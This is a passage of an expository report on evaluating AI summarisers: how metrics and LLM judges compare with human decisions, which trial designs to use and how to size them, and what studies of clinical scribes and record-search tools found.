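The journalists' text would have scored 1 on ROUGE if it had been the reference, because it would have been compared with itself. Yet five of the six investors did worst with it in the morning, and all three people did best with one of GPT-4o's versions of the closing report.

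The evidence for any particular ranking is weak. Each investor made only three or four trades per digest, or about 110 per version if they read all 30 days' digests. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the trades from one day are not independent. Depending on how closely the stocks move together, the 95% interval around each investor's accuracy is somewhere between ±9 and ±18 points, which covers most of the differences between versions. The investors might also have recognised the same day in more than one digest. One of the three worked in finance and had seven years' investing experience, while the others had two and four, so they cannot represent investors in general. Accuracy also ignores how much money a trade gained or lost.

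### Language models in place of human readers

Huang and colleagues argue that people are too variable to serve as a standard test, and propose using LLMs acting as investors instead. A model with fixed settings gives much more repeatable answers, so other researchers can rerun the evaluation, and it costs far less than hiring investors. But repeatable answers are useful only if they resemble those of the people who will read the text.

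In this study they did so only half the time. For morning briefs, both the models and the people did worst on average with the journalists' version. For closing reports, the two groups' results put the three versions in opposite orders. The models did best with the journalists' report, averaging 61.9%, while the people did worst with it, averaging 46.9%. A publisher that relied on the models would have chosen the report that helped its readers least. Without Person C's 75%, a different version would come first for the people, but the journalists' report would still have the lowest average or nearly the lowest. The models also traded far more often, making about 13 purchases from each of the journalists' morning briefs, compared with fewer than three for the people.

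The models may also have had an unfair advantage over the human investors, who were forbidden to look up what the market did next. The example digest that Huang and colleagues print describes events of early June 2020, years before developers trained these models, so the models might have learned the outcome in training.

Hsu and Tan found a similar mismatch with a different kind of model. On the 200 restaurant pairs, their prediction model was right 85.5% of the time with DecSum's summaries and 66.0% with PreSumm's. The model gained almost 20 points and people gained five, but DecSum had chosen its sentences to suit that model. The model also did better with PreSumm's summaries than with randomly chosen sentences (58.0%), while people did slightly worse with PreSumm's.

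Evaluators can use LLM readers to screen many versions of a summary cheaply before testing with people, provided someone has checked that LLMs and people respond alike on the same task. Evaluators also need to know how responses vary between people, since a summary that helps specialists may mislead beginners. Testing with people is not needed when another program will act on the summary, because the model is then the real reader.

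### What replaced ROUGE, and how it compares with readers' choices

By 2026, researchers were using factuality checks as well as experts and LLM judges. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) attributes this to the weak correlation between word-matching metrics and factual accuracy. One such check, FActScore, splits a summary into separate claims and looks for support for each in the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a prompt that accepts a sentence only if the source supports every factual claim in it. The prompt would correct ROUGE's error by rejecting "Do not stop warfarin" and accepting "Withhold the anticoagulant". But it would also accept every sentence of an otherwise accurate summary that never mentioned warfarin.

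Experts can also check summaries for omissions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4's summaries of simulated patient records got an average rating of 7.00 out of 10, against 7.39 for clinicians' summaries, but GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information. Only a test with treatment decisions could show which difference matters more. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports high expert ratings for LLM summaries of guidance on knee rehabilitation, and likewise leaves decision quality to future research.

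LLM judges can apply the same criteria to thousands of summaries, and researchers usually validate them against human raters. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases about German court decisions, a judge's scores ranked ten model configurations in nearly the same order as people did (a Spearman correlation of magnitude 0.94). Agreement on individual summaries tends to be lower. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with experts on 320 news summaries, using Krippendorff's α, for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but below zero on fluency. The fluency result may partly reflect the judges' instructions to look for formatting problems, since all the summaries were in lower case.

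Those summaries came from SummEval, a 2021 collection of news summaries with human ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same collection to study 17 judges, so it too compares them only with people's opinions of a text. (Judges may also favour one version of a system over another for irrelevant reasons.)

In a study closer to real use, Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions that arose in their own work. For each of 140 questions, the volunteers compared four summaries of relevant research in pairs and chose the ones that met their needs. None of the metrics agreed with these choices much more often than chance. Agreement (α) was 0.08 for ROUGE-1, and −0.04 and −0.10 for the overall scores from two LLM judges. Scores that took account of the reader's profession and needs did no better.

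The comparison put ROUGE at a disadvantage because the "reference" was only a list of the papers' titles. The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Prometheus 7B, were also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which might do better. And a reader may prefer a summary that is pleasant but misleading, so choosing a summary is not the same as making a good decision with it.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the decisions of LLMs rather than people. The researchers had models condense about 600 quarterly reports and earnings calls from large American companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook for each company's shares was bad, neutral or good. Their verdict changed in 7.0% of cases when they reread the full text, and in 31.5% when they instead read a summary by GPT-5.4 mini.

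The summaries were fluent and plausible, but they tended to keep the main results and drop the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, the models returned to their original verdict in 37% of the cases where it had changed, compared with 16–19% when they added other facts. Telling the summariser to preserve such context reduced the share of changed verdicts from 31.5% to 21.2%. A factuality check would not detect these omissions, since each remaining sentence can be true.

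A changed verdict is not necessarily a worse one, because the verdict based on the full report could be wrong. But in a commercial forecasting product, predictions of the next quarter's share returns were also less accurate when based on ordinary summaries than when based on the full reports. Human analysts might react differently from the models. Neither study tested whether current factuality checks or LLM judges predict people's decisions.

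### Testing a metric against a decision

A hospital could use the following method to test whether an automatic score identifies which record summaries help doctors avoid dangerous prescriptions.

1. Specialists read the full records, without summaries, and agree on which drugs the admitting doctor should stop, change or continue. Some records should call for no change, or a doctor could do well by stopping everything.
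2. The evaluators collect summaries of each record from several current systems. They also make edited copies: one without the crucial warning, one with an added "not", and one with the same content in different words. A useful metric should fall for the harmful edits and stay nearly constant for the harmless one.
3. They compute all the candidate scores before any doctor takes part. They include a very simple one, such as length, as a minimum for the others to beat.
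4. They assign summaries to doctors at random, so that nobody sees two versions of the same record. Some doctors get only the full record, for comparison. All of them work under realistic time pressure, and can open the full record if they could do so on the ward.
5. They record each decision and the time it took, and count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.
6. They compare scores with decisions at the level at which the hospital will use the metric. To catch bad summaries, it must distinguish between summaries of the same record. To choose a supplier, it must rank systems correctly, which takes many more than eight systems to establish.
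7. They repeat the test on new records and on systems that had no part in the choice of metric.

For step 6, suppose the hospital has two summaries for each of 40 records and ten doctors read each summary, making 800 decisions in all. In 26 of the 40 pairs (65%), the metric gives the higher score to the summary that led to more correct decisions. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 80%, so the metric may be hardly better than chance. With 200 records and the same success rate, the interval would be 58% to 72%.

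The evaluators should also look at the pairs that the metric got wrong. If those pairs include most of the summaries with an added "not", the metric is unsuitable for catching dangerous summaries, even if its overall success rate is high.

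## Choosing a comparison: trials, A/B tests and weaker designs

Even a metric that predicts doctors' decisions in a test cannot show whether a summariser will change what happens to patients once a hospital deploys it. To find out, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the system, and study designs differ mainly in how they make that estimate. The usual designs, from strongest to weakest, are the individually randomised trial, the cluster-randomised trial, the A/B test, the staged rollout, the before-and-after study and observation without a comparison. This order is only a guide, since a large A/B test can be more informative than a small trial.

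### Individually randomised trials

In an individually randomised trial, researchers assign each person to a group by chance. They need to be able to treat the groups differently, recruit enough people to detect a plausible effect, and measure the outcome the same way for everyone. If they manage this, a difference too large to be chance must come from what the groups received.

The STOP system wrote letters encouraging smokers to quit, based on their answers to a four-page questionnaire. Lennox, Osman and colleagues tested it on 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen (*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, 2001). One group received a tailored letter. Another received a fixed letter, roughly what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later the researchers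 asked everyone whether they had smoked in the past week, and tested the saliva of people who said they had not.

| Group | People | Confirmed quitters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tailored letter** | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| **Fixed letter** | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| **No letter** | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The tailored letter did no better than the fixed one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.7 percentage points worse to 1.0 better, so tailoring is unlikely to have had a large benefit. The fixed letter may have helped some people quit, but its advantage over no letter could be due to chance (p = 0.07 after adjustment for differences between the groups).

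Without the fixed letter, the trial would have compared only 3.5% with 2.6%, which might have looked like a promising start for personalised letters, even though a standard letter did at least as well. Softer measures would also have misled the researchers. People were more likely to remember the tailored letter than the fixed one (64% and 46%) and to keep it (29% and 19%), but 21% of those who had received no such letter also said they remembered one. Of the 154 people who said they had quit, the researchers could confirm only 89.

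Lennox and colleagues counted everyone else as a smoker, including people who never replied, and analysed all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to. This is an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Dropping the people who did not reply could have made the groups different again, because those who stay in touch may be those doing well.

Reiter, Robertson and colleagues report in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* that the trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000. It could not show why tailoring failed. The content of a doctor's letter may hardly matter, or useful tailoring may require more information than a questionnaire can collect. STOP's rules may also have been poor, since they put practical advice on quitting in only about a third of the tailored letters, while every fixed letter contained it. Or the tailored letters may have helped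 some groups, such as heavy smokers, but too few people in those groups quit for the trial to detect the effect. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, although a clinic deciding whether to buy STOP does not.

Randomisation also does not make participants typical. Only 42% of people who received a valid invitation to the STOP trial replied, and those who did not might have responded differently to a letter.

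### Randomising clinicians and communities

If a clinician uses a diagnostic assistant with every second patient, what the clinician learns from it with one patient may help the next, who is in the comparison group. To limit this *contamination*, researchers often randomise clinicians instead of patients, as in the Kenyan trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Content moderation has a similar problem. If a platform applies a new filter to a random half of posts, the same people read and answer posts from both halves, and someone whose post is removed may write the next one more carefully. The platform can avoid most of this by randomising whole communities.

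Contamination usually makes a system look less effective than it is. If treatment fails for 1.5% of patients with an assistant and 2.0% without it, the true reduction is 0.5 percentage points. If the comparison group gets a fifth of that benefit, its failure rate falls to 1.9% and the study finds a reduction of only 0.4 points. But contamination can also exaggerate an effect. A filter might drive abusive users out of the communities that have it and into those that don't, which would increase abuse in the comparison communities and make the filter look more effective than it is.

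In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers assign such groups of people (the clusters) by chance. This requires many clusters, because if only three clinics had the assistant and three did not, an outbreak of disease at one of them could decide the result. Staff can also bias the trial after the assignment, for example by sending difficult cases to the clinicians who have the assistant. An analysis that treats patients of the same clinician as independent will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

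### Calculating the sample size

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose researchers want 80% power, at the 5% significance level, to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% (the rate in the Kenyan trial's control group) to 1.5%. With individual randomisation, the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

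The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. So n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving the difference that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients they need.

A cluster-randomised trial needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The *intra-cluster correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. If each clinician sees m patients, researchers multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

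Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 91 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the trial needs about 20,500 patients per group. The ICC is an assumption, not an estimate from the Kenyan data, and the required sample size depends heavily on it.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Patients per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 10,800 | 119 |
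| **0.001** | 1.09 | 11,800 | 130 |
| **0.01** | 1.90 | 20,500 | 225 |
| **0.05** | 5.50 | 59,400 | 653 |

The Kenyan researchers planned for only 9,000 patients in total because they aimed to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%, and assumed a design effect of 1.5.

Each additional patient per clinician adds less information than the last. With an ICC of 0.01, a clinician's 91 patients provide as much information as 48 unrelated patients, and even an unlimited number would provide no more than 100. The trial therefore needs at least 108 clinicians per group, however many patients each one sees.

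Even with contamination, a trial that randomises patients can sometimes need fewer of them than one that randomises clinicians. If a fifth of the benefit reaches the control group, randomising patients requires about 16,400 per group, compared with 20,500 when randomising clinicians. But the patient-randomised trial would underestimate the benefit by a fifth, and researchers rarely know in advance how much contamination there will be. If they need to know the size of the benefit, for example to compare it with the cost, randomising clinicians is usually safer.

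A wrong guess about the outcome rate can also leave a trial too small. Lennox and colleagues expected 8% of smokers to quit without a letter and wanted to detect a rise to 13%, which required 590 people per group. They recruited about 850 per group, but only 2.6% of the people without a letter quit. At that rate, the trial had 80% power only if the letter doubled the quit rate.

### A/B tests

An A/B test is a randomised trial that a website or app runs on its own users. It needs software that can show different versions to different people, and an outcome that the site already records. This makes it cheap, which may explain why 37 of the 45 impact evaluations that Reiter found in the ACL Anthology were A/B tests and only one, STOP, was a clinical trial. But an A/B test usually measures only what people do on the site within days or weeks.

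The online marketplace Etsy had been using a general translation engine that treated "clutch" as a car part, though Etsy's sellers nearly always meant a purse. For *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing*, Russell and Gillespie (2016) trained three engines to translate the site's text from English into French. All three beat the general engine on BLEU, a score that, like ROUGE, counts word sequences shared with a reference text. But the only one that bilingual raters clearly preferred to the general engine had the smallest gain in BLEU.

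Russell and Gillespie tested that engine on the site for 66 days. Software assigned 88,106 visitors to the old or the new engine by their browser's ID, so that returning visitors would see the same one. The share of visits that included a purchase was 8.7% higher with the new engine, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 14.8%. This increase is relative, so if 2% of visits with the old engine included a purchase, 2.17% would with the new one. Etsy kept the actual rates confidential, so readers cannot work out how many extra sales the engine produced.

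The result is good evidence that better translation increased purchases, but the test had weaknesses. The groups contained 43,306 and 44,800 visitors. Russell and Gillespie do not give the intended split, but if it was equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests, so the software may have assigned or counted some visitors incorrectly. They also randomised browsers but measured purchases per visit, and do not explain how they allowed for several visits by the same person.

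Contamination is possible here too. Someone who shops on both a phone and a laptop may see both engines, which would hide part of the effect. But many of Etsy's goods are one of a kind, so a shopper with the new engine may buy something that a shopper with the old one would have bought. The test would then count one more purchase for the new engine and one fewer for the old, even though the site gained no sale. Because Etsy had more than 40 million listings, such cases probably made little difference.

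### Staged rollouts

In a *staged rollout*, an organisation introduces a system to some users or sites before others. The organisation needs to set a schedule and take the same measurements at every site throughout. If a hospital gives a summariser to two of its ten wards each month, in random order, the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. Letting wards volunteer to go first would make the comparison unfair.

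Changes over time can mislead evaluators even when users are assigned at random. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a week and gives a new translation engine to a random 10% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. The engine has no effect on purchases, but a sale in the second week raises the purchase rate from 2% to 4% in both groups. Over the two weeks, 2,200 of the 60,000 visitors with the new engine buy something (3.7%), compared with 3,800 of the 140,000 with the old one (2.7%). The new engine seems to have raised the purchase rate by 35%, but only because a larger share of its visitors came during the sale. The shop should compare the engines within each week and then combine the two results.

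There is also no concurrent comparison once everyone has the system. The developers of the address-matching system in Reiter's survey used it for 10% of traffic, then 50%, then 100%, and reported significant improvements during a week at each stage. In the last week no traffic used the old system, so any improvement must have been relative to an earlier period.

### Before-and-after studies and observation

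A *before-and-after study* compares the same people or sites before and after they start using a system. It needs little more than records from both periods, so it suits an organisation that plans to give everyone the system at once. Reiter, in *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, cites one that found clinicians spent 20% less time writing documents with a new tool. Such a study can show that something changed, but the cause may be a new form, a quieter season or growing experience rather than the system. If managers buy a tool after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better even without it.

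The STOP trial shows how large this error can be. Everyone in the trial smoked at the start, so a before-and-after study of the tailored letter alone would have counted all 30 people who quit as the letter's effect. About 22 of them would have quit anyway, judging by the quit rate in the group that received no letter.

Evaluators can improve the design by also measuring sites that don't get the system. Suppose the time to write a note falls from 10 minutes to 8 at clinics with a new tool, and from 10 to 9 at clinics without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or one minute saved per note. This *difference-in-differences* estimate is correct only if both sets of clinics would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Several months of earlier data can show whether they had been changing at the same rate.

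*Observation without a comparison* needs only data from people using the system. Reiter describes a program that searched patients' notes for signs of Covid and identified 6,360 people who had it. This shows that the program worked on real records, but not how many of those patients doctors would have found without it. Observation can also reveal harms and declines in a system's performance. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend continuously monitoring patients' outcomes after deployment as a warning system, but stress that this cannot show whether the AI caused a change.

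### Trials that date quickly

Fosset and colleagues, writing about models that predict risks, argue that conventional trials suit AI badly because they often take more than a year, by which time developers may have replaced the model. LLMs change at least as fast. Medicine can also change during a trial. In 2016, for example, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis, and researchers running a trial of a sepsis alarm at the time would have had to deal with a new definition of their outcome.

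Part of the delay comes from publication. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks, but a journal didn't accept their paper until almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled. A clinic network that runs its own trial can act on the results much sooner.

Some results also remain useful after the model is replaced. In the UK experiment with medical scenarios, people did badly partly because they left out symptoms and did not use correct suggestions, and a more accurate model would not necessarily solve either problem. If a trial records the system's output, the user's decision and the action that followed, evaluators can see at which step the benefit was lost. Clinicians who ignore good advice will probably keep doing so even if the next version gives wrong advice less often.

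Fosset and colleagues favour borrowing from *adaptive platform trials*, which keep recruiting and can add new treatments or drop unsuccessful ones. A hospital could add each new version of a model as another group without setting up a new trial. It would still have to recruit enough patients for each version and compare them with a comparison group from the same period. In the example above, adding a version every three months would take 82,000 patients a year, not counting the comparison group. The objection therefore remains strong for small changes and rare outcomes. A health service can realistically use such trials to decide whether to have an assistant or to test a major upgrade, but not to check every new prompt.

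### Withholding a system that might help

Usually nobody knows yet whether a system helps, which weakens another objection, that it may be unethical to deny people a helpful system. STOP's developers drew on experts and an established theory of how people quit, yet the tailored letter did no better than the fixed one. An untested system can also harm the people who receive it, so the ethical concern applies to both groups.

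Researchers can reduce the disadvantage of being in the comparison group. Lennox and colleagues told the people without a letter that they would receive one at the end of the study if either letter proved effective. A staged rollout gives everyone the system eventually. If a hospital has licences for only half its doctors, drawing lots is a fair way to allocate them. An independent safety board can recommend stopping a trial that appears to be harming people.

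The objection to withholding a system for a test holds when there is already good evidence that the system prevents serious harm. A platform should not, for example, switch off an effective filter for child abuse material to measure its benefit. It can still compare the current filter with a new one, which will show which is better but not how much good either does.

### What to fix in advance

Researchers should name a primary outcome and write down exactly how and when they will measure it. The STOP researchers, for example, counted anyone who had smoked "even a puff" in the previous seven days as a smoker. Lennox and colleagues found that heavy smokers who did not quit were 76% more likely to move closer to quitting with the tailored letter than with no letter. They did this analysis after the main one, so they treat the result as a finding for another study to confirm.

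The plan should also specify the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, and what will happen if the supplier changes the model. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) point out in *Authors' Reply* that a name like "GPT-4" can cover versions that behave differently. The Kenyan paper lists the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so readers cannot be sure which version the first clinicians used.

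A *stopping rule* states when the study will end and what would end it early. Without one, evaluators may keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look good. If a system has no effect, testing for one at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Evaluators can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Russell and Gillespie do not explain why they stopped after 66 days. If they had checked every week, they would have needed a significance threshold of about 0.01 at each check to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The rise in purchases (p = 0.005) would meet that threshold, but the rise in items added to shopping carts (p = 0.047) would not.

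### Reporting guidelines in 2026

Researchers should follow the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) and its AI extension, SPIRIT-AI, when writing a trial protocol. For the final report, they should use CONSORT (2025) and its AI extension, CONSORT-AI. The CONSORT checklist covers why a trial ended and how staff actually delivered the intervention. Reports of trials that randomise clinicians should also follow CONSORT's extension for cluster trials. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies that come before a full trial.

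SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI both date from 2020, before LLMs were common in medicine, and there is not yet a guideline specifically for trials of generative AI. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of such trials in medicine. Only 12% cited CONSORT-AI, 23% fully reported the model version and 27% gave the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). The standard for reporting the version was strict, because a report had to answer several related questions, such as whether the version had changed during the trial. CONSORT-AI does not cover the system prompt or the model's settings, so following it would not give another team enough information to repeat the trial.

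The review also shows that few of these trials could have detected a change in a rare outcome. The median trial had 100 participants. With 50 people in each group, a trial has 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 76%, but almost no power to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. In 23% of the reports, the trials used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real patients, so they were task-based evaluations even though they were randomised.

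## Summaries in daily work: time, errors and changed decisions

Summarisers in hospitals usually save their users some time, though less in real use than in simulations. Researchers know less about errors in the notes that doctors sign, and very little about what the next reader of those notes decides.

### Editing generated notes

In the mock consultations that Moramarco and colleagues used, clinicians took longer to correct a generated note than one written by the consulting doctor because there was more to correct. Generated notes had an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. Editing time correlated more strongly with omissions than with incorrect statements (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.60), perhaps because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one.

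These figures don't compare editing with writing. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) had compared the two on mock consultations and found that editing was faster. In Moramarco's later study of 20 clinicians with real patients, editing saved 9% of the time. A doctor who spends five minutes on each note and sees 20 patients a day would save nine minutes a day.

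The seven months of real use showed how much time clinicians saved during a normal working day and whether the notes in patients' records contained more mistakes, neither of which mock consultations could show. The study also lasted long enough for clinicians to get used to the tool, whereas a one-afternoon test mostly measures how beginners use it. In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (2022), clinicians' first mock consultations were disjointed because they kept glancing at the generated text. All of them began by comparing it with their own notes after the call, but by their last consultation 65% were reading or using it during the call. The seven-month study had no comparison group, so something other than the tool may explain part of the 9%.

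### The Scout trial

Scout, a tool built at Duke University's health system, searches a patient's record to answer a question or fill in a form, and links each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. A senior physician in each specialty wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for a meeting of specialists, and chose ten patients' records. Each participant did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record software, and which they used first was random. Participants did not work on patients they already knew.

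The average case took 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 minutes with it, including the wait for Scout's answers. This was 37.6% less time (95% interval 31% to 44%). Participants also rated the work as less demanding with Scout (24 points out of 100) than without it (33).

The physicians who had written the tasks then graded the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones came from Scout. Gao and colleagues wanted to rule out a drop in quality of more than half a point, and they succeeded. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (−0.20 to 0.61), relevance was 0.05 higher (−0.33 to 0.43) and completeness was 0.84 higher (0.44 to 1.24). Participants nevertheless thought they had done slightly worse with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the information themselves.

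Average grades can hide rare but serious mistakes. Each method produced 100 results, so a mistake that lowered one Scout result's grade by eight points would have lowered Scout's average by only 0.08. Even zero such mistakes in 100 results would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

The trial was randomised but task-based, since the completed forms did not affect anyone's care. Scout would probably save less time for a doctor who already knows the patient. Scout saved much more time than the summaries in the heart-failure study by Verma and colleagues, which had an uncertain estimated saving of 0.85 minutes. This may be because Scout's users could ask for exactly what their form required, while Verma's physicians got a ready-made summary.

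Duke made Scout available to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months, most of them before or just after that launch. Of the 342 people who started early enough to have a sixth month of data, 45.9% used Scout in that month. Many clinicians evidently find it worth using, but Yeh and colleagues did not measure its accuracy again or examine patient outcomes.

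### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

An *ambient scribe* records a visit and drafts the note from the conversation. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes, Nabla or DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of working. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week University of Wisconsin trial of a scribe made by Abridge. Its 66 clinicians started using the scribe in three waves, in random order (a *stepped-wedge* design). The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

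| | UCLA: Nabla | UCLA: DAX Copilot | Wisconsin: Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of the scribe** | 29.5% of visits | 33.5% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| **Time spent on notes** | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −20 minutes per eight-hour day (−26 to −15) |
| **Work exhaustion** | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | Share with high exhaustion: 35.4%, down from 56.1% |
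| **Errors** | Physicians noticed significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | The same | Average accuracy rating of 4.44 out of 5 |

The UCLA researchers compared whole groups, including the visits in which physicians did not turn the scribe on. The 9.5% saving is therefore the effect of offering Nabla, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying licences. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits with Nabla, and those visits were otherwise typical, the saving in those visits was about 32%. In Wisconsin, only clinicians who were willing to use a scribe could join, which may be why they used it more.

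Results for one ambient scribe may not apply to another. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), physicians at Duke tried two products in random order, and one saved more time and satisfied users more.

The effect on burnout is harder to interpret. Physicians with DAX Copilot reported less exhaustion even though they did not clearly save time. The scribe may have made the work less tiring without shortening it. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may answer more positively. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after clinicians used a scribe for 30 days, but that study had no comparison group.

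Clinicians also tend to overestimate how much time they save. In a Stanford pilot of software that drafted summaries of hospital stays, more than 65% of the physicians thought it saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and could have been due to chance, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Evaluators should therefore measure time from software logs rather than surveys.

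Simulations can also exaggerate savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took 69.1% less time with a scribe in simulated primary care visits. RheumNow describes a study of five US hospitals over more than two years, in which scribe users spent 16 minutes (10%) less a day on documentation. Part of the gap may arise because clinicians use the scribe every time in a simulation but often don't in practice.

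The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled several studies and estimated that scribes reduce documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a 1.10 reduction to a 0.61 increase. The individual trials are more informative than this average because a hospital buys a particular product for a particular group of doctors.

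### Errors in the signed note

Drafts contain many errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of scribes' drafts had at least one error, and another in which 26.3% of key clinical facts were missing or wrong. But doctors edit drafts before signing them, so the error rate that matters for patients is the one in the signed note.

Few studies have measured that rate well. Reiter reports that in Moramarco's study of real use, reviewers checked 20 handwritten notes and 20 edited ones and found slightly fewer mistakes in the edited notes. But this sample is too small to rule out a large change in either direction. If each set contained 26 errors (1.3 per note, the rate of incorrect statements in doctors' notes from the mock consultations), the 95% interval for the ratio between the two error rates would run from about 0.6 to 1.7.

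Editing doesn't necessarily restore what a draft leaves out. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that notes made with a scribe, even after doctors had added to them, were longer but recorded fewer symptoms than notes doctors wrote themselves. The scribe often missed findings from the physical examination because doctors had not said them aloud. Its summaries were also worse when patients switched between languages, a problem that could be missed in an average across all patients.

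A single quality score can also hide such trade-offs. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The generated notes had a higher total score and were more thorough (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94), but they were slightly less accurate (4.67, compared with 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

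Omissions are particularly hard to count. Physicians in the Stanford pilot gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented facts in 2%. They rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. But a physician who forgets a fact will not notice that the summary omits it. Clinicians also disagree about what a note needs. In the mock consultations, their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was only 0.37 on the number of omissions, compared with 0.54 for incorrect statements.

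LLM judges do not yet solve this problem. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each claim in 70 of Scout's outputs against the patient's record, and it flagged 51 claims. They then checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs by hand. The judge had flagged 17 of these claims, but 11 of the 17 were supported by the record and two others were correct but lacked a proper citation. It had missed no unsupported claims in these outputs, so it could help decide which claims a person should check. But like other factuality checks, it is poorly suited to finding omissions.

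### How an accurate summary can change a decision

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead to a different decision than the full record would. Suppose a patient leaves hospital with a slightly high potassium level and needs another blood test within a week. If the summary omits the test, the family doctor may not order it. The doctor may also miss it if it appears in the last line, after two paragraphs about an operation. Emphasis can also affect the decision. "The infection has not cleared, but it is improving" and "The infection is improving, but it has not cleared" state the same facts, but the second version may prompt an earlier appointment.

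The omissions in the Stanford pilot included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. Physicians also complained that some important details were not prominent enough. They caught these problems during review, and none changed the immediate treatment. A family doctor who receives only the summary is less likely to catch them.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries changed the tone or emphasis of their sources. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and used another model to classify each text as positive, neutral or negative. The summary fell into a different category from its source in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94%, it resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. The models, which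 included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

Reducing one distortion can worsen another. When Alessa and colleagues made a Llama model less likely to choose negative words, the share of review summaries that changed the review's tone fell from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) also found that news summaries by 27 models often used selective emphasis more than summaries by people did. The rates were higher for science and public health. Neither study measured what readers then decided.

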